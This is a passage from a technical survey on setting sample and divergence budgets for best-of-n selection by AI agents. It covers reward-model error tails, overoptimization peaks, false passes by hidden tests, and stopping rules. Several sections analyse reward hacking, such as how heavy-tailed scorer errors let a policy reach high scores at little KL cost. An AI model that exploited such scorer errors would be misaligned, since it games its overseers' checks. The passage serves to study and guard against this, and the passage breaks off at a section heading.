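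Consider candidates that are right or wrong, where a correct one scores one point higher before the error is added. Let f be the probability density of the error. A candidate with score s is either correct with an error of s − 1 or wrong with an error of s. Seeing the score therefore multiplies the odds that the candidate is correct by

f(s − 1) / f(s).

| Kind of error | What happens to this ratio at high scores | Quality as n grows |
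|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (the bell curve) | Grows without limit | Keeps rising, ever more slowly |
| Laplace (exponential tails) | Settles at a constant | Rises to a plateau |
| Heavy-tailed (such as Student's t or Pareto) | Falls back to 1 | Returns to the base policy's average |
| Gaussian, but more variable for bad candidates | The formula no longer applies, and the odds fall to zero | Ends below the base policy's average |

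With Gaussian errors, each further point of error is much less likely than the one before, so high quality becomes the better explanation for a high score. With Laplace errors of scale 1, an extra point always makes an error e times rarer. If 60% of the base policy's candidates are correct, the odds of a correct pick rise from 1.5 to 4.1, and quality levels off at 80%. With heavy tails, an enormous error is hardly less likely than a slightly smaller one, so an extreme score is almost no evidence of quality. Only the last two rows can produce a peak. With heavy tails, quality eventually returns to its starting level, so there must be a peak if any number of samples beats a random pick.

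Gui and colleagues simulated all four kinds of error with up to 512 samples. Quality never clearly fell with Gaussian errors of constant spread or with Laplace errors. It fell in every simulation with Student's t errors of 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees mean heavier tails. With 30 degrees of freedom, quality must also fall eventually, but it was still at its highest at 512 samples. A more accurate scorer delayed the fall but didn't prevent it. With the heaviest tails, raising the correlation between score and quality from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak from 12 samples to 32.

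Errors that varied more for bad candidates did the most damage. Quality peaked between 4 and 32 samples in four of the six simulations, and in the worst case best-of-512 did worse than a random pick. Rank accuracy was 0.828 in one of those four, so good accuracy doesn't rule out a peak in principle, even though every bad pairing in PPE had low accuracy.

This may be the common case in practice. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* reports scores from six reward models on pools of 10,000 responses per problem. Correct responses had higher scores on average, but the scores of wrong responses were often more spread out. If both sets of scores are Gaussian, the best wrong response catches up with the best correct one at roughly

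n = exp[(difference in means)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)].

If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations by 0.5, the formula gives about 7 samples, but if the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it gives about 3,000. The formula gives a crossover rather than the exact peak, but it explains how one study can find overoptimization common in pools of 10,000 while another finds it rare in pools of 32. A small error in measuring the spread of the scores can also move the predicted turning point by a factor of hundreds.

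Gui and colleagues suggest identifying the kind of error a scorer makes by plotting the logarithm of the share of wrong candidates that score above s against s. The line bends down for Gaussian errors, is straight for Laplace errors and flattens out for heavy-tailed ones. They didn't try this on PPE, where each prompt has only 32 responses. Even a large pool can mislead, because a tiny fraction of heavy-tailed errors eventually determines the outcome. Rescaling the scores also changes the shape of the line, even though it doesn't change which candidate wins. Comparing how common correct and wrong candidates are near the top of the ranking avoids that last problem.

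### Extrapolating a fitted curve

A formula fitted to a small pool may not predict the peak at a larger n. The formula of Gao and colleagues held far beyond the data they fitted it to, but that was for one family of reward models, and another scorer may not have the same kind of tail.

Dorner et al. (2026) prove in *ROC-N-Reroll* that performance at a large number of samples, n, generally cannot be predicted from performance at small n. They describe a scorer by its ROC curve, which plots the share of correct candidates above a threshold against the share of wrong ones as the threshold moves. Results at large n depend on the corner of the curve where the threshold is so high that almost nothing passes. Two scorers whose curves differ only in that corner can therefore perform alike at small n but differently at large n.

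Iyengar compared forecasts with real results for several kinds of selection. One experiment used a simulated verifier that accepts some wrong answers, so success levels off as n grows. A power law fitted to 32 pilot samples per task kept rising and missed by an average of 7.6 points over budgets up to 8,192, while a formula that models the verifier's errors missed by 1.9. But for a coding agent that submits the highest-scoring of up to 16 runs, the power law did better, with an average error of 1.6 points against 3.3. The more detailed formula was very sensitive to its assumption about the top scores: replacing the measured tails with Gaussian ones turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7.

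Knowing more about the scorer therefore doesn't guarantee a better forecast. A fitted curve can help an operator decide whether a bigger pool is worth testing, but only results from that pool can justify a higher cap.

### Sampling error in the location of a peak

Within the range that a pool does cover, the main source of error is the limited number of tasks. If an agent solves 60% of 500 tasks, the standard error is

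√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) = 0.022,

or about 2.2 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends more than 4 points either way. Using every attempt in the pool doesn't remove the luck of which tasks are in it.

Comparing two sample sizes on the same tasks is more precise than this suggests, because most tasks have the same outcome at both sizes. Suppose that going from four samples to eight turns 6% of tasks from failure to success and 4% from success to failure. The gain is 2 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is still too uncertain to act on. An 80% chance of detecting such a gain would require about 2,000 tasks.

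Apparent peaks of this size are common. Gui and colleagues used four reward models to rank 256 answers to each of 500 MATH-500 problems and 1,319 GSM8K problems. Seven of the eight quality curves peaked before n = 256, at between 12 and 160 samples. From its peak to n = 256, each of the seven lost at most 0.7 points, and none of the losses was distinguishable from zero. An operator who set the cap at each curve's highest point would have chosen caps that differed by up to a factor of 13 for no good reason.

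Gui and colleagues count a fall as real only if a *simultaneous* 95% interval for the loss lies above zero. The interval covers all the possible peaks at once, which allows for the chance that the highest point was highest partly by luck.

An operator can choose a good budget even when the measured success rate is inaccurate. Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT, which uses a small labelled pilot to decide how many samples to draw, from which models, and how much checking to do. On programming contest problems, its largest forecasting errors averaged between 3.2 and 8.5 points, depending on the compute budget, but the options it chose were only 0.2 to 1.2 points worse than the best in hindsight. Most of the forecasting error arose because the two halves of the task set differed in difficulty, by as much as 3 to 8 points. That difference affects every option alike, so it cancels when the planner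 compares them. An operator should therefore trust the difference between two budgets measured on the same tasks more than the success rate measured at either.

### Mixed tasks and mixed models

A pool's average can be accurate and still be wrong for part of the agent's work, and a peak measured on a mixture of models may be wrong for every model in it. Eurus-RM-7B's average curve on MBPP+ peaks at two samples. On programs by Llama 3 8B, its tail excess was +0.130 and the loss from the peak to n = 32 was 0.011. On programs by Claude 3 Haiku, the figures were −0.127 and 0.178. The tail excess also changed sign from one base policy to another in the other five bad pairings.

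Mixing easy and hard tasks has a similar effect. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024), Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied agents that keep sampling until a program passes its unit tests. They generated 200 solutions to each problem in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. They accepted solutions that passed the original tests, then used a more thorough set, HumanEval+, to check whether those solutions were correct. The share of accepted programs that were wrong grew as they allowed more attempts.

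That can't happen on a single problem, where every attempt has the same chance of being correct and the same chance of fooling the tests. If a is the probability that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s the probability that it is accepted at all, then the probability of submitting a correct program within n attempts is

(a/s) × [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ].

This never falls as n grows, and it levels off at a/s, the share of accepted programs that are correct. If 40% of attempts are correct and the tests accept 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones, the limit is 75%. The agent reaches 69.5% with four attempts and 74.6% with eight. In the experiment, the share of wrong programs rises with n because the agent solves the easy problems in the first few attempts, and more of the passing programs are wrong on the hard problems that remain. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports the same pattern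 in mathematics, where solutions that passed a checker only after many attempts were more often false.

A peak appears once wrong programs are penalised. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct program a value of 1 and, in one version, a wrong one a value of −4. The best limit was then five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with free compute. For any single problem, the best limit would be either zero or as high as possible, so the intermediate peak comes entirely from the mixture of problems.

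The remedy is to measure a separate curve for each kind of task, but this increases the sampling error. If an operator divides 500 tasks into ten groups of 50, the standard error for each group is about 7 points at a 60% success rate. Separate curves are probably worth measuring only for a few large groups that differ in an obvious way, such as language or type of bug.

### When the trusted label is wrong

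All these calculations assume that the trusted label is right. For coding agents, that label usually comes from hidden tests, which also miss bugs. *SWE-ABS* (2026) identifies two reasons: some tests never run the code that the patch affects, and others run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially correct.

Estimates of how often a passing patch is wrong vary widely. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, in which an average of 7.8% of passing patches were wrong. *UTBoost* (2025) found 15.7%, but only on the 26 tasks where its extra tests had already exposed a gap. *SWE-Proof* (2026) gives the highest figure, 26.8%. Its auditor wrote new tests aimed at each patch that had passed every official test, and overturned the patch if it failed a new test that the reference solution passed. Some of the overturned patches may be legitimate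 alternatives, since a bug report doesn't specify every detail of the reference solution's behaviour. The estimates also rise with the effort put into finding faults, so the lower ones probably miss some.

An error that is equally common at every score rank barely affects the choice of budget. If 15% of passing patches are wrong at every rank, true quality is 0.85 times measured quality at every n, so the peak doesn't move. Errors are dangerous when they are concentrated in the top ranks, as happens when a judge shares the scorer's mistakes.

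In the earlier example, quality rises with score from 0.4 to 0.78 and then drops to 0.2 in the top 5%, and the true peak is at three samples. If the hidden tests wrongly pass three quarters of the bad patches in that top 5%, measured quality there is 0.8, so the curve appears to rise all the way. At 32 samples the operator measures 0.79, while true quality is 0.31, far below the 0.57 that the agent would achieve with no selection. Neither a larger pool nor a second half of the data would reveal the mistake, because the labels are wrong in the same way everywhere.

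More checks from the same source may not help either. *Verification Trap* (2026) tested selection among 64 programs when the task description contained a false premise, and measured how often the selector chose a wrong program when a correct one was available. Increasing the number of model-written tests from 5 to as many as 30 lowered that rate by at most 0.4 points on one benchmark and about 3 on the other.

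Language-model judges can also make the same mistakes. In Iyengar's analysis of eight judges, a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems were each accepted by at least six judges. Taking the majority of nine judgments, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA the same procedure cut that share by a quarter, so it is worth testing whether voting helps before relying on it.

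An error rate measured for one base policy doesn't apply to another. Iyengar found that the original HumanEval tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B, an early open model, but 31% of those by GPT-4o. Stroebl and colleagues found that passing programs are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. Both can be true because weak models write many more wrong programs, even though the tests catch a larger share of them.

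The most useful check is to have experts review some of the winning candidates that passed the hidden tests, at both a small n and the largest n under consideration. If the share of false passes is much higher at the large n, the measured peak is too high. With 100 reviews at each setting and a false-pass rate of around 15%, the difference has a standard error of about 5 points. This is precise enough to detect the severe failure in the example, but not a modest error in the cap.

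## How large should a divergence budget be?

An operator can use a labelled pool to find the best number of candidates, but sometimes the number is fixed for another reason. For example, a team may run 64 attempts in parallel because its hardware allows it, yet want to select less aggressively than best-of-64 does. Other selection methods have a continuous setting instead of a count. In both cases, the operator needs a divergence limit in nats and a way to convert it into a setting.

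### Exponential tilting and soft best-of-n

For a given divergence budget K, the distribution with the highest expected score is an *exponential tilt* of the base policy:

q(y) = p(y) · exp(λ s(y)) / Z.

Here s(y) is the score of output y, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The *inverse temperature* λ sets the strength of selection. At λ = 0 the tilt is the base policy, and as λ grows the tilt concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. An agent can't sample from the tilt directly, because Z is a sum over every possible output.

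*Soft best-of-n*, which *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) introduced, approximates the tilt with a limited number of candidates:

1. Draw n candidates from the base policy.
2. Score each one.
3. Pick one at random, giving candidate i a probability proportional to exp(λ sᵢ).

With λ = 0 this is a random pick, and with a very large λ it is ordinary best-of-n. The notation can mislead anyone copying a setting, because Khalaf and colleagues use λ for the inverse temperature, as here, while the original paper uses it for the temperature, which is 1/λ in the notation used here.

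Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, but soft best-of-n also uses their size. Doubling every score has the same effect as doubling λ, so a value of λ that suits one scorer may not suit another. Replacing each score with its percentile among the base policy's scores on the same task removes this problem.

Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, proved a bound that links λ to nats. If all scores lie between 0 and R, then

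KL ≤ log [ n / (1 + (n − 1) e^(−λR)) ].

Setting the right-hand side equal to K and solving gives

λ = (1/R) · log [ (n − 1) / (n e^(−K) − 1) ],

provided that K is less than log n. For 64 candidates, scores from 0 to 1 and a budget of 2 nats, λ is 2.1. This is safe but very cautious, because the bound has to hold for the worst possible distribution of scores. If the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, λ = 2.1 uses only about 0.16 of the 2 nats, and using all of them takes a λ of a little over 20.

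It's better to estimate the divergence from a pool of scored candidates, which needs no quality labels. Aouad and colleagues did this with 8,192 responses per prompt. They gave each response in the pool a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(λ sᵢ), scaled so that the weights add up to 1. With S responses in the pool, the divergence is

KL = Σ wᵢ log(S wᵢ).

An operator can raise λ until this estimate, averaged over tasks, reaches K. The estimate cannot exceed log S, so it understates the divergence from strong selection when the pool is small.

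Softer selection seems to help mainly when the reward model is weak. Aminian and colleagues had a 1-billion-parameter language model answer questions designed to provoke unsafe replies, and used a language-model judge as the measure of true quality. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large n under best-of-n, and soft best-of-n reduced the damage. But an operator could also reduce that damage by drawing fewer candidates, so softer selection is most useful when n has to stay large.

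### Best-of-Poisson and a conversion table

Khalaf and colleagues propose another method, *Best-of-Poisson*, which keeps the top candidate but randomizes how many the agent draws:

1. Draw a whole number m from a Poisson distribution with mean μ.
2. Draw m + 1 candidates from the base policy.
3. Keep the one with the highest score.

The winner's score percentile u then has density (μu + 1)e^(μ(u−1)), which is the best-of-n density n uⁿ⁻¹ averaged over the random n. If no two candidates have the same score, the divergence is exactly

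KL = e^(−μ−1) [Ei(μ + 1) − Ei(1)] / μ + log(μ + 1) − 1,

where Ei is the exponential integral, a function in most numerical libraries. The formula rises with μ, so an operator can find the μ for any budget by bisection. The table gives the settings for five budgets. The tilting column assumes that scores are percentiles.

| Divergence budget (nats) | Best-of-n: largest n | Best-of-Poisson: average number of candidates (μ + 1) | Tilting: λ |
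|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3 | 4.0 | 4.1 |
| 1 | 6 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 2 | 19 | 20.0 | 20.1 |
| 3 | 53 | 54.6 | 54.6 |
| 4 | 147 | 148.4 | 148.4 |

From about 2 nats upward, all three settings are close to e^(K+1), so each extra nat multiplies them by about 2.7. The methods also perform almost identically. At 2 nats, each selects an output at the 95th percentile of scores on average. Khalaf and colleagues calculate that Best-of-Poisson needs at most 0.007 nats more than the optimal tilt to reach the same average percentile. For plain best-of-n, the difference is at most about 0.02 nats, so efficiency is not a reason to stop using it.

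Best-of-Poisson gives finer control at small budgets. Best-of-2 has a divergence of 0.19 nats and best-of-3 has 0.43, and Best-of-Poisson can hit any value in between. But the number of runs varies from task to task, which makes the bill unpredictable. With an average of 20 runs per task, the actual number would usually be between 11 and 29.

None of this determines which K is best. An operator with quality labels can use a condition for tilting from Khalaf and colleagues: quality peaks when score and quality have zero covariance among the outputs that the tilted policy selects. While the covariance is positive, the higher-scoring of those outputs are still better on average, so raising λ improves quality. HedgeTune solves this equation the same way it solves the one for best-of-n.

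### Tying the budget to the scorer's training data

An operator without a labelled pool might still know the size of the scorer's training set. Aouad and colleagues ask how K should depend on M, the number of pairwise preference comparisons in that set.

In their model there is a large stock of possible responses, whose true qualities are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response relevant with probability p, and the base policy chooses among the relevant ones without regard to quality. They prove that no use of the comparisons, however clever, can improve average quality by more than

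σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The part with K follows from a standard inequality. Moving a distribution by K nats can raise the average of any quantity f to at most K + log E[e^f], where E is the average under the original distribution. Let f be t times a response's quality relative to the average, where t > 0. Because quality is normal, log E[e^f] is at most t²σ²/2, and dividing by t shows that the gain in average quality is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest when t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

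The part with M comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The data contain no information about other responses, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws. The same exponential argument, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, bounds that expected maximum by σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

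The smaller of the two limits applies, so Aouad and colleagues recommend that K grow like log(pM). Below that level, some of the information in the data goes unused, and raising the budget above it adds no further gain. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only log 10, or about 2.3, more nats. In best-of-n sampling, that means roughly ten times as many candidates, but going from 4 to 6.3 nats raises the maximum gain by only about 25%.

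Even that may be too high. To show that a gain of this order is achievable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset with a comparison for every pair among about √(2M) responses, which ranks them completely. The gain then depends on log(p√(2M)), so ten times as much data adds only 1.15 nats. The theory doesn't determine which slope is right for an ordinary dataset.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody measures p in practice. Aouad and colleagues call it a stylized measure of how well preference data carry over from one prompt to another, and they don't estimate it in their experiments. With 300,000 comparisons and p = 1/1,000, log(1 + 2pM) is 6.4 nats, or about 1,600 candidates. With p = 1/10,000, it is 4.1 nats, or about 165 candidates. The rule therefore can't supply a first budget. At most, an operator who has already measured the peak for one scorer can use it to guess how far that peak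 might move after retraining the scorer on more data.

The theorem also doesn't predict a peak. In the proof that the gain is achievable, the scorer gives each response its expected quality given the data. With such a scorer, average quality equals average score, so selecting harder can never reduce average quality, and the gain levels off at the limit. Real scorers make systematic errors that this model leaves out.

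### What the log M experiments measured

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with Gao and colleagues' gold-and-proxy setup, using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest covered two prompts and the largest 1,000. They ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, which corresponds to a divergence of about 8 nats.

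The highest average quality each scorer reached at any n was close to linear in √(log M), with R² between 0.95 and 0.99 across ten combinations of scorer size, label noise and selection method. For the smallest scorer with noise-free labels, R² was 0.992, compared with 0.803 for a straight line fitted against √M and 0.571 for one fitted against M. The relationship also held when noise flipped about a third of the labels.

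The evidence for the square root is weaker. A fit against plain log M gave an R² of 0.990 for the same scorer, and statistical tests couldn't distinguish the two forms at that size. The tests favoured √(log M) for the two larger scorers with noise-free labels.

Aouad and colleagues fitted only the height of each peak, not the n at which it occurred, so they haven't tested whether the best K grows like log(pM). Their results are good evidence that more preference data brings slowly diminishing returns, but not for any particular divergence budget.

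### Large scores at almost no divergence

A KL limit offers one guarantee, Pinsker's inequality. If quality runs from 0 to 1, a divergence of K nats can't change its average by more than √(K/2) in either direction. At 0.02 nats, the success rate stays within 10 percentage points of the base policy's. At 2 nats, the bound is 100 percentage points, so it guarantees nothing. At useful budgets, then, how well a KL limit protects quality depends on the kind of errors the scorer makes.

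Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that a KL limit can fail completely if scores have a heavy tail. Suppose the share of the base policy's outputs that score above t is 1/t³, for t of 1 or more. The average score is 1.5, and one output in a billion scores above 1,000. Now change the policy so that those outputs appear 1% of the time, and scale down everything else to make room. The average score jumps to about 16.5, but the divergence is only

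0.01 × log(0.01 / 10⁻⁹) + 0.99 × log 0.99 ≈ 0.15 nats.

With a threshold of 100,000 and a frequency of 0.01%, the average score is the same and the divergence is 0.002 nats. By raising the threshold further, the policy can reach the same score with as little divergence as you like. If those extreme scores are all mistakes, quality doesn't improve, since almost every output is ordinary. A light tail would require much more divergence. If the share of scores above t were e^(−t), producing scores above 1,000 1% of the time would take about 10 nats.

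This objection mainly concerns trained policies. An agent that picks one of n whole runs can't multiply the probability of any run by more than n, because it has to draw a run before it can choose it. The example multiplies some probabilities by ten million, so reproducing it this way would take at least ten million candidates. A smaller sample budget therefore rules out the example, even though a divergence budget allows it. The protection weakens when the agent selects at every step, because the factors multiply. With four candidates at each of 50 steps, a run's probability can increase by a factor of up to 4⁵⁰.

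Kwa and colleagues also consider a policy that maximizes the score under a fixed KL limit. They argue informally, without a proof, that its quality would probably end up close to the base policy's, because once the average score is large, making rare extreme outputs more extreme raises it more than improving ordinary outputs does.

The reward models they tested, a small OpenAssistant model and Starling-7B, don't appear to have heavy tails. Across tens of thousands of sequences, most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and one, for Starling on random text, was ambiguous. They also searched for text that Starling would overrate. The best example they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of divergence, and it would raise the average score by about 0.02.

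Light-tailed errors don't guarantee that quality will rise, so quality still needs to be checked. Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the KL penalty keeps raising quality if errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality, but they doubt that real errors are independent. They suggest that this lack of independence is why Gao and colleagues saw quality fall. In Kwa and colleagues' counterexample, errors are normally distributed and average zero at every quality level, but they vary more for mediocre outputs than for very good or very bad ones, so selecting the highest scores returns mediocre outputs. A Starling reward model of the same size was the least accurate of the six bad scorers that Gui and colleagues found on Python problems.

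### Chi-squared limits and coverage

A different measure of distance deals with the heavy-tail example. The *chi-squared divergence* is

χ²(q‖p) = the average of q(y)/p(y) over outputs drawn from q, minus 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so large ratios raise chi-squared much more than they raise KL. In the example, the change with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100,000, and the one with 0.002 nats has about ten million. Moving the threshold further out lowers KL but raises chi-squared.

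Chi-squared also gives a direct bound on the damage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, use the fact that

average scoring error after selection ≤ √(1 + χ²) × ε,

where ε is the scorer's root-mean-square error on the base policy's ordinary outputs. They call 1 + χ² the *coverage* coefficient. It is small if the base policy already produces the selected outputs fairly often. The bound says nothing if the mean squared error is infinite, so very heavy tails can still defeat it.

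For best-of-n without ties, the coverage coefficient is n²/(2n − 1), or roughly n/2. An operator can use this to calculate a sample budget from the error they will tolerate. Suppose scores and quality both range from 0 to 1, the scorer's typical error is 0.1, and the operator will accept an average error of 0.3 on the selected outputs. The coefficient can then be at most 9, which allows 17 candidates. If the typical error is 0.2, the limit is 3 candidates.

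This is a worst-case calculation, and it is often too strict to use for right-or-wrong tasks. A scorer that always outputs 0.5 has an error of 0.5. A fairly good scorer might have an error of 0.3, which is still too high for the same tolerance to allow even two candidates. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that using mean squared error may make their bounds conservative.

In best-of-n, a single number sets both how widely the agent searches and how hard it selects. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, separates the two with a penalty η on chi-squared divergence:

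1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Give each candidate the weight max(0, (s − c)/η), where s is its score, and choose the cutoff c so that the weights average 1.
3. Go through a set of candidates in order, accepting each with a probability proportional to its weight, and use the first one accepted. If there is none, use one more draw from the base policy.

The weight rises linearly above the cutoff, whereas tilting makes it rise exponentially. With scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and η = 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8, so the agent uses only the top 20% of outputs and makes none of them more than ten times as likely as under the base policy. Drawing more candidates brings the agent closer to this distribution without making it optimize harder against the scorer. Huang and colleagues prove that the guarantee on quality holds however large N becomes, and that no algorithm can improve on it by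 more than a constant factor. They also show that in some cases no choice of λ lets KL tilting meet this guarantee. But the best η depends on the scorer's error and the base policy's coverage, which an operator usually doesn't know.

In experiments with mathematics and science questions, the method mostly protected against bad scorers. With Phi-3-Mini as the base policy and the weakest reward model, best-of-8,192 reduced accuracy on GSM8K by 5.6%, while InferenceTimePessimism barely changed it. With the strongest reward model, best-of-8,192 raised accuracy by 13.1% and InferenceTimePessimism raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were within the noise. The comparison also favoured the new method, because Huang and colleagues used the best η but didn't tune n for best-of-n. They suspect that a well-chosen n is already close to optimal when answers are simply right or wrong, as they are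 for most coding agents.

### A budget from the scorer's correlation with quality

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, reach a similar limit from a quantity that is easier to estimate, the correlation r between score and true quality under the base policy. Measure both in standard deviations from the base policy's average. The score then equals r times quality plus √(1 − r²) times a leftover term that is uncorrelated with quality. Selection can raise the average of the leftover by at most √χ². It follows that

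r × (gain in quality) ≥ (gain in score) − √((1 − r²) χ²).

If the right-hand side is positive, selection has certainly improved quality. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the matching strength for a penalty during training as √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the score.

Suppose that scores are normally distributed and the agent uses best-of-n. The inequality then guarantees an improvement over a single draw at the following correlations:

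| Number of candidates | Smallest correlation that guarantees a gain |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.21 |
| 4 | 0.42 |
| 16 | 0.76 |
| 64 | 0.91 |

An operator can estimate r from far fewer labels than a full quality curve requires, because every labelled candidate contributes to the estimate, not just the likely winners. As with score ranks, the comparison has to be among candidates for the same task. The table is conservative, since selection among 64 candidates may well help at a correlation of 0.6 even though the correlation alone isn't enough to prove it.

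For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues limit divergence in *occupancy*, meaning how often the agent reaches each state and takes each action there. The usual KL penalty compares only the choice of action in each state, so it may barely increase when a small change in one action leads the agent to situations it almost never meets in ordinary runs.

The experiments covered traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose control and the training of a language model from human feedback. Occupancy limits gave better results on the true objective than action limits in every environment, and chi-squared tended to be less sensitive than KL to the exact strength of the penalty. The experiments trained new policies, using a neural network to estimate the divergence, rather than selecting among a deployed agent's candidates. To copy the approach, an operator would have to train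 a classifier to tell runs with selection from runs without it.

### Fitting the weights instead of a limit

An operator with a labelled pool can also skip the budget and fit the selection rule directly. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) does this for soft best-of-n with several scorers. Its method, the "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool" (SLOP), takes a weighted sum of the scores and picks a candidate with a probability that depends exponentially on that sum. One of the scores is the base policy's log-probability for the candidate, so the fit also sets how much the model's own confidence counts.

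To fit the weights, Wang and colleagues sample candidates for about 200 tasks and label each one. They start with every weight at 1 and use gradient ascent to maximize the average quality of the selected candidates. An optional penalty on large weights keeps the selection from becoming too sharp.

One test used ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, and an artificial scorer with adjustable accuracy. The base model alone was right 63.4% of the time. When the scorer was right less than about 40% of the time, the fitted weight became negative, because a scorer that usually picks wrong answers helps to rule them out. Wang and colleagues note that the method is essentially HedgeTune if the weight can't be negative and the base policy's temperature stays fixed.

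The other test used school mathematics problems, with up to 200 sampled solutions per problem and the average log-probabilities of four small language models as scores. On problems outside the calibration set, the method's accuracy generally rose more steadily with the number of samples than the accuracy of best-of-n with any single score. When the strongest of the four models wrote the solutions, all the methods finished within a few points of each other. Taking the candidate with the highest combined score did even better than picking at random by weight, so the gain came from better scoring, not softer selection.

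Every candidate needs a label, so 200 tasks with 16 agent runs each would require 3,200 labelled runs. SLOP also has no target in nats, so the fitted weights determine its divergence. An operator with a separate divergence limit would have to estimate the divergence from the pool afterwards and scale the weights down if it was too high.

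## Can the budget be decided separately for each task during the run?

A cap measured on a labelled pool is the same for every task, but the best number of samples can differ a lot between tasks. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, a separate cap for each kind worked much better than one cap for both. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026) reports a milder case in image generation. Accuracy over all 398 prompts was still rising at 32 samples, but accuracy on the prompts that involved new objects peaked at 20 and then fell by only 0.6 points, which could easily be noise.

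An operator can't measure a separate quality curve for each new task, but during the run the agent has the scores of the candidates it has drawn so far. It can use these scores to save compute by stopping once another sample is unlikely to improve the result enough to justify the extra compute. It is much harder to tell from the scores whether the scorer is reliable on this task.

### Stopping when another sample isn't worth its cost

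In the Pandora's Box problem, which Martin Weitzman analysed in 1978, each box holds a random prize and costs something to open. You can open as many boxes as you like and keep the best prize. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, apply this to best-of-n. Each candidate is a box, its score is the prize, and the cost of generating it, c, is the cost of opening the box.

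Let s be the score of the next candidate. Weitzman's rule sets a threshold τ such that

average of max(0, s − τ) = c.

When the best score so far equals τ, the expected gain from one more sample equals its cost. The agent should draw again if its best score is below τ and stop otherwise. The threshold stays the same throughout the run because earlier draws don't affect the next one and their cost is already spent. The agent only needs to look one sample ahead because the best score never goes down, so once another sample isn't worth its cost, no later one will be.

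Suppose that scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that another sample is worth drawing only if it improves the score by at least 0.005 on average. The average improvement over a score of τ is (1 − τ)²/2, which equals 0.005 when τ is 0.9, so the agent stops at the first candidate that scores at least 0.9. One candidate in ten does, so the agent draws ten on average, though it may stop after one or need thirty. If the required improvement is 0.02, the threshold falls to 0.8 and the average to five samples.

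### Learning the threshold during the run

The rule needs the distribution of scores for the current task, which the agent doesn't know in advance. Scores also have different scales on different prompts, so one fixed threshold won't work for all of them. Kalayci and colleagues estimate both the distribution and the scale as the samples come in:

1. Draw a minimum number of candidates and score them.
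2. Fit an exponential curve to the upper half of the scores, after exponentiating them.
3. Use the fit to estimate the 99th percentile of scores for this task, and treat that score, m, as the mark of a fully acceptable answer.
4. Convert the best score so far, s, into an "acceptance rate". This is 1 if s is at least m, and 2eˢ/(eˢ + eᵐ) otherwise.
5. Compute the stopping threshold for the acceptance rate, using an upper confidence limit on the fitted curve.
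6. Stop if the best candidate reaches the threshold. Otherwise draw one more and return to step 2.

The confidence limit starts wide and narrows as scores accumulate, so the agent tends to draw slightly too many samples rather than too few. The conversion in step 4 comes from the Bradley–Terry model, which treats a difference in score as the log odds that a person would prefer one answer to the other. An answer that scores one point below the mark has an acceptance rate of 0.54. An operator who can't say how much quality is worth can instead set a target acceptance rate, such as 0.9, and have the agent stop when it reaches that rate.

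Because m is a percentile of the model's own candidates, an "acceptable" answer only has to score well compared with the other candidates for that task. If every candidate is wrong, the best-scoring ones still get an acceptance rate of 1.

Kalayci and colleagues tested the method on 200 prompts, half from AlpacaFarm and half from HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an assistant. Four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered each prompt, and two reward models scored the answers, giving 1,600 combinations of prompt, language model and reward model. Each combination had 960 answers, which the researchers replayed in 100 random orders.

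- With sampling costs between 0.02% and 0.2% of the value of an accepted answer, the method matched or beat the most profitable fixed n in nearly all profiles. The operator would have to know that n in advance, whereas the method doesn't need it.
- Against a fixed n with the same average number of samples, it found the higher-scoring answer more than 54% of the time at most costs, where 50% would be a tie.
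- For target acceptance rates of 0.75 and above, it used 15–35% fewer samples than the fixed n that reached the same rate. The savings were largest for the strictest targets.

In the last two comparisons, the researchers chose the fixed n separately for each prompt, so the savings come from stopping early on lucky draws. An operator who now uses one n for every prompt might save more. But a stopping rule takes longer, because the agent has to wait for each score before deciding whether to continue, whereas it could make 16 fixed attempts in parallel.

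### Why a stopping rule doesn't detect a bad scorer

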